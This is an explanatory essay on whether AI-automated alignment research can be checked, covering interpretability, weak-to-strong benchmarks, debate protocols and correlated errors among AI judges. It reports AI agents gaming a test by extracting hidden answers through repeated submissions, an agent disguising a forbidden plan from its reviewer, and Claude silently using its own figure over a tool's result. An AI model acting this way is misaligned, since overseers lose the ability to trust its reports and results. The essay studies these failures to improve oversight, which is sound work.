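Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deception by itself. The tools capture only part of what happens inside a model, so finding no sign of deception does not show that the model isn't deceptive. He doesn't expect questioning a model to be fully reliable either, and would use interpretability as one safeguard among several.

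The later results mostly support him. In the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.6 openly wrote that it suspected a test more often than the natural language autoencoder detected that suspicion. The tool takes too much compute to run on a whole long reply, so the researchers sampled 50 points from each, and these often missed the passage expressing the suspicion.

Combining methods worked better in another case from the same model's audit. Researchers asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. An automated audit of its behaviour found this. Descriptions of its activations then suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had relied on that figure, and a separate method for tracing what influenced the answer supported this. The correct answer was 491, so Claude's response would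 have passed a check of the arithmetic. But a model that uses its own figure without saying so may well do the same when it has miscalculated and the tool is right.

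## Alignment research done by AI and checked by AI

Anthropic has used AI agents to audit models and to do other parts of alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people want. A false pass can be especially harmful here. If a company concludes from faulty research that its next model is safe, it may release a dangerous model and use it for the research meant to keep later models safe.

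### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to train AI systems whose work they can't judge reliably. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, study a small version of this problem, in which a weak model takes the humans' place. It looks at pairs of chatbot replies and labels the better one, with many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The task is to train the stronger model so that it doesn't simply copy its teacher's mistakes. The score for each method is

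(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy),

where the best possible accuracy is what the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60 per cent right, the best possible is 80 and the student gets 75, the score is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked to the test and keep the best one.

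The agents also found ways to get the answers out of the test. An agent can change only one answer and submit again. If the score rises, the new answer is right. With 1,000 questions, 1,001 submissions would reveal every answer. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. In a mathematics version of the task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. In a version about judging computer code, agents simply ran the code. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they blocked one trick, the agents found others. The team detected and disqualified such entries, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

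Tests on data the agents hadn't worked with give better evidence. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, where the gain was half a point, which could easily have been noise. That method wasn't the best one, having scored 0.78 in the original experiment, so the result doesn't show how the best one would have done.

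### Ten faults with benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, made the check harder to game. They chose ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to bypass a model's safety training. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small model. Each method had about half an hour on one processor.

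The agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root. A method that fixed 90 per cent of the problem on two benchmarks and nothing on the third would have an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of zero. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. For each fault, they also held back one more benchmark that the agents couldn't access.

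The best methods closed 26 per cent (flattery) to 96 per cent (reward hacking) of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. Comparing averages makes the difference look bigger. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average and the human proposals 20 per cent, but the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the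 best human proposal. Chen and colleagues sensibly don't treat this as a direct contest. A principal may not care who would win a fair contest, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the researchers were paid $150.

A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer that had to approve it. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for its fault. But the monitor and the agents it watched were all Claude Opus 4.8, so the 2.4 per cent rate covers only the cheating that the model detected in copies of itself. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

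### Judging the work and judging its maker

Researchers could score both experiments because people already knew what a good result looked like. In the first, the correct labels existed and the researchers hid them from the agents. When the student really is better than any human, nobody will have those labels, so a method could fail without any score showing it.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields they can check whether a number went up. In most of science they also have to interpret experiments and decide which to run next, but an experiment or a mathematical proof can still show that they are wrong. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, they can only evaluate the work by thinking and arguing about it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual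 advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions.

Some alignment research is conceptual, such as working out what could go wrong with systems that don't exist yet, or deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a new model is safe. Carlsmith thinks people have a much weaker record of judging such work than of judging experiments.

Carlsmith also separates evaluation that focuses on the output from evaluation that focuses on the process. A reader can assess a textbook on string theory by working through its claims, or by finding out who wrote and reviewed it. Ouchi used "process" to mean the steps of the work. Carlsmith also includes what the maker is like, so examining its past results, testing its behaviour and using interpretability all count as evaluating the process.

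In practice, people judge work both by its content and by what they know about whoever produced it. A detective believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because few people could invent such a story. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if it came from someone who could easily invent one. A proof that passes Lean's kernel is equally good whoever wrote it, but the credibility of most research depends partly on who did it, as the alibi's does. Reviewers of a colleague's paper assume that she was trying to get it right, and they have less reason to assume this about an AI agent.

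### Can a client buy research she couldn't do?

A client who can't tell good research from bad will pay for whatever looks good. Wentworth made this argument with household goods, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies it to alignment research. The paper assumes that the agents are not trying to sabotage anything, but training an agent on human approval still removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model under test that it is being tested.

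Scientists have often corrected the bad judgements of earlier scientists. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and later experiments and theory showed that they were wrong. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can rely on this kind of correction, because researchers may discover a mistake only after releasing a dangerous model.

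People regularly judge research they could not have done. Many physicists who could not have come up with relativity could still check it. Wen and colleagues say they understood and verified their agents' methods in far less time than they would have needed to propose them. Carlsmith adds that, for now, AI agents only need to match the best human researchers, whose work humans already evaluate, though he grants that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

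This reply works for research that an experiment or a proof could contradict. It is much weaker when the client has to decide what many results add up to, as another example from Bowkis and colleagues suggests. Suppose an agent writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next model is not scheming, meaning that it has no hidden objective. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of scheming is 50 per cent beforehand, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose they all rest on one assumption about how models work, and there is still a one in ten chance that the assumption is wrong and the papers provide no evidence. The chance of scheming is then about 5 per cent, fifty times higher. Each paper could still be correct about the evidence it reports, and a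 reviewer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

### Two AI systems and a judge

If people can't find the flaws, another AI system might point them out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) turn this into a game in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

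Alice and Bob are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to be able to settle the point on which the argument ends, but he doesn't have to compare every destination.

Counting primes shows why this could work for questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone. There are 25 prime numbers up to 100, but Alice says there are 26. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says there are 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. The upper half actually has 10, so Bob challenges that count and Alice has to split it again. After at most seven splits, she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge only has to check that her totals add up and notice that 91 is 7 × 13.

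Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, debate can settle the same wide class of problems as interactive proofs, even if the judge can do only quick calculations. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to check very little of the debate, since the number of places to check grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. But the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who applies a fixed rule without error. As Irving and colleagues say, only experiments can settle whether lying is harder than refuting a lie when the judge is a person.

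Unlimited computing power matters because Bob has to know where the lie is. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two primes. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. A quick test can show Bob that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. He knows that one of her claims about the ranges is false but can't tell which, because finding a factor could take longer than the age of the universe. Alice can't tell either, but she still wins the debate. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it has occurred in experiments with debate as well as in theory.

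In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now gives the probability that each is true. Alice picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim until they reach one small enough for a human to judge. The further off his estimate was in the direction she named, the larger her reward. If one of a hundred claims is false and neither of them can find it, Bob can give each a 1 per cent chance of being false. Alice then has almost nothing to gain, because his estimate is probably about right for whichever claim she picks.

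They prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob, and that Bob has a strategy that beats a dishonest Alice on average without using much more computing than she does. The proof assumes that the human judges the small claims at the end correctly. An honest Alice must also know the answers to her own smaller claims and have a "stable" argument, meaning that small errors in those claims rarely overturn the conclusion. If every honest argument for a true claim is unstable, the debate will reject the claim, which is a false fail. Three of the paper's authors found a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier version, caused by a faulty definition of stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

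*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method whose guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published studies are sound and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob checks one at random and has at least a 25 per cent chance of picking one she is wrong about. If Alice says that only 50 studies support the claim, being wrong about one could make the claim false, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as 2 per cent. The rules therefore let him object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

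Each study may need an argument of its own. With three layers like this, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie and ends with one human judgement, so about 190 judgements are enough to catch it with 95 per cent confidence. Checking everything at the bottom would take 99 × 99 × 99, or about 970,000 judgements. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than debate if it relies only on human judgements and uses no information about how people reach them.

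The restriction on sensitive arguments excludes a lot. A mathematical proof is as sensitive as an argument can be, but a proof checker can check every step. An argument that a model is safe because it has none of twenty dangerous tendencies is just as sensitive, and no comparable checker exists for it. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that some of the small claims would still be matters of judgement, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, and that experts may disagree about them. They add that existing forms of debate have no good way to combine uncertain claims that are likely to be wrong together, like the ten papers.

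### How often models make the same mistakes

Catalini, Hui and Wu assumed that an AI checker would share many of the agent's blind spots, and others have since measured the overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, their votes are worth about

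k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. The correlation on the main set of 1,000 questions was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. The majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94 per cent.

The nine models were wrong about 32 per cent of the time on average. The correlation between their errors implies that when one model is wrong, a second is also wrong about 59 per cent of the time. Their unanimous answers were wrong on about one question in eleven, while those of independent judges would have been wrong on about one in ten thousand.

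These were short questions on which people often disagree, and the models are no longer the best available, but newer models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models acting as judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves.

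A second model's approval is some evidence that the research is sound, but, as with two proof checkers, a principal can't assume the errors are independent and multiply the error rates. A different kind of check, such as rerunning the experiment on new data, would be more useful than a tenth model's opinion.

Debate doesn't depend on votes, but shared mistakes can undermine it too. In the original version, Bob can't challenge a mistake that he would have made himself. Li and colleagues' method is better protected because Bob picks claims at random, so he doesn't need to know which are false. This protection works only if a person judges the final claim. Irving and colleagues expected that judging every debate would take too much human time, and suggested training a model to predict the human's verdict, which would bring back the problem of shared mistakes.

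### Choosing a method and declaring a model safe

A company can already have AI agents search for training methods that fix a fault in a model, and judge those methods by their results, when the fault is well known and has several good benchmarks. The company doesn't have to understand how the agents came up with a method, but it does need to keep some tests where the agents can't reach them and try the winning method on other data and larger models. If a bad method passes the first round, the later tests will probably expose it, and the company will have wasted some computing.

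An agent that also chose the benchmarks would be deciding how its own work is judged. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that their methods may have damaged abilities they didn't measure.

Whether a score is good enough depends on the decision it is used for. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the model trained on this data had closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. The version Anthropic released had closed 72 per cent. This result is a good reason to try the data in a larger experiment but a poor reason to release the model, because Sonnet 5 had been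 working to raise this score, the audit covered only ten faults, and nobody had tested whether the improvement would survive further training.

Carlsmith hopes to use the research that can be checked to improve the checking of the rest. For example, researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether an AI debate helps those people notice them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them with AI help. Either experiment would give a false-pass rate for conceptual work, which nobody has now, but only for the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant.
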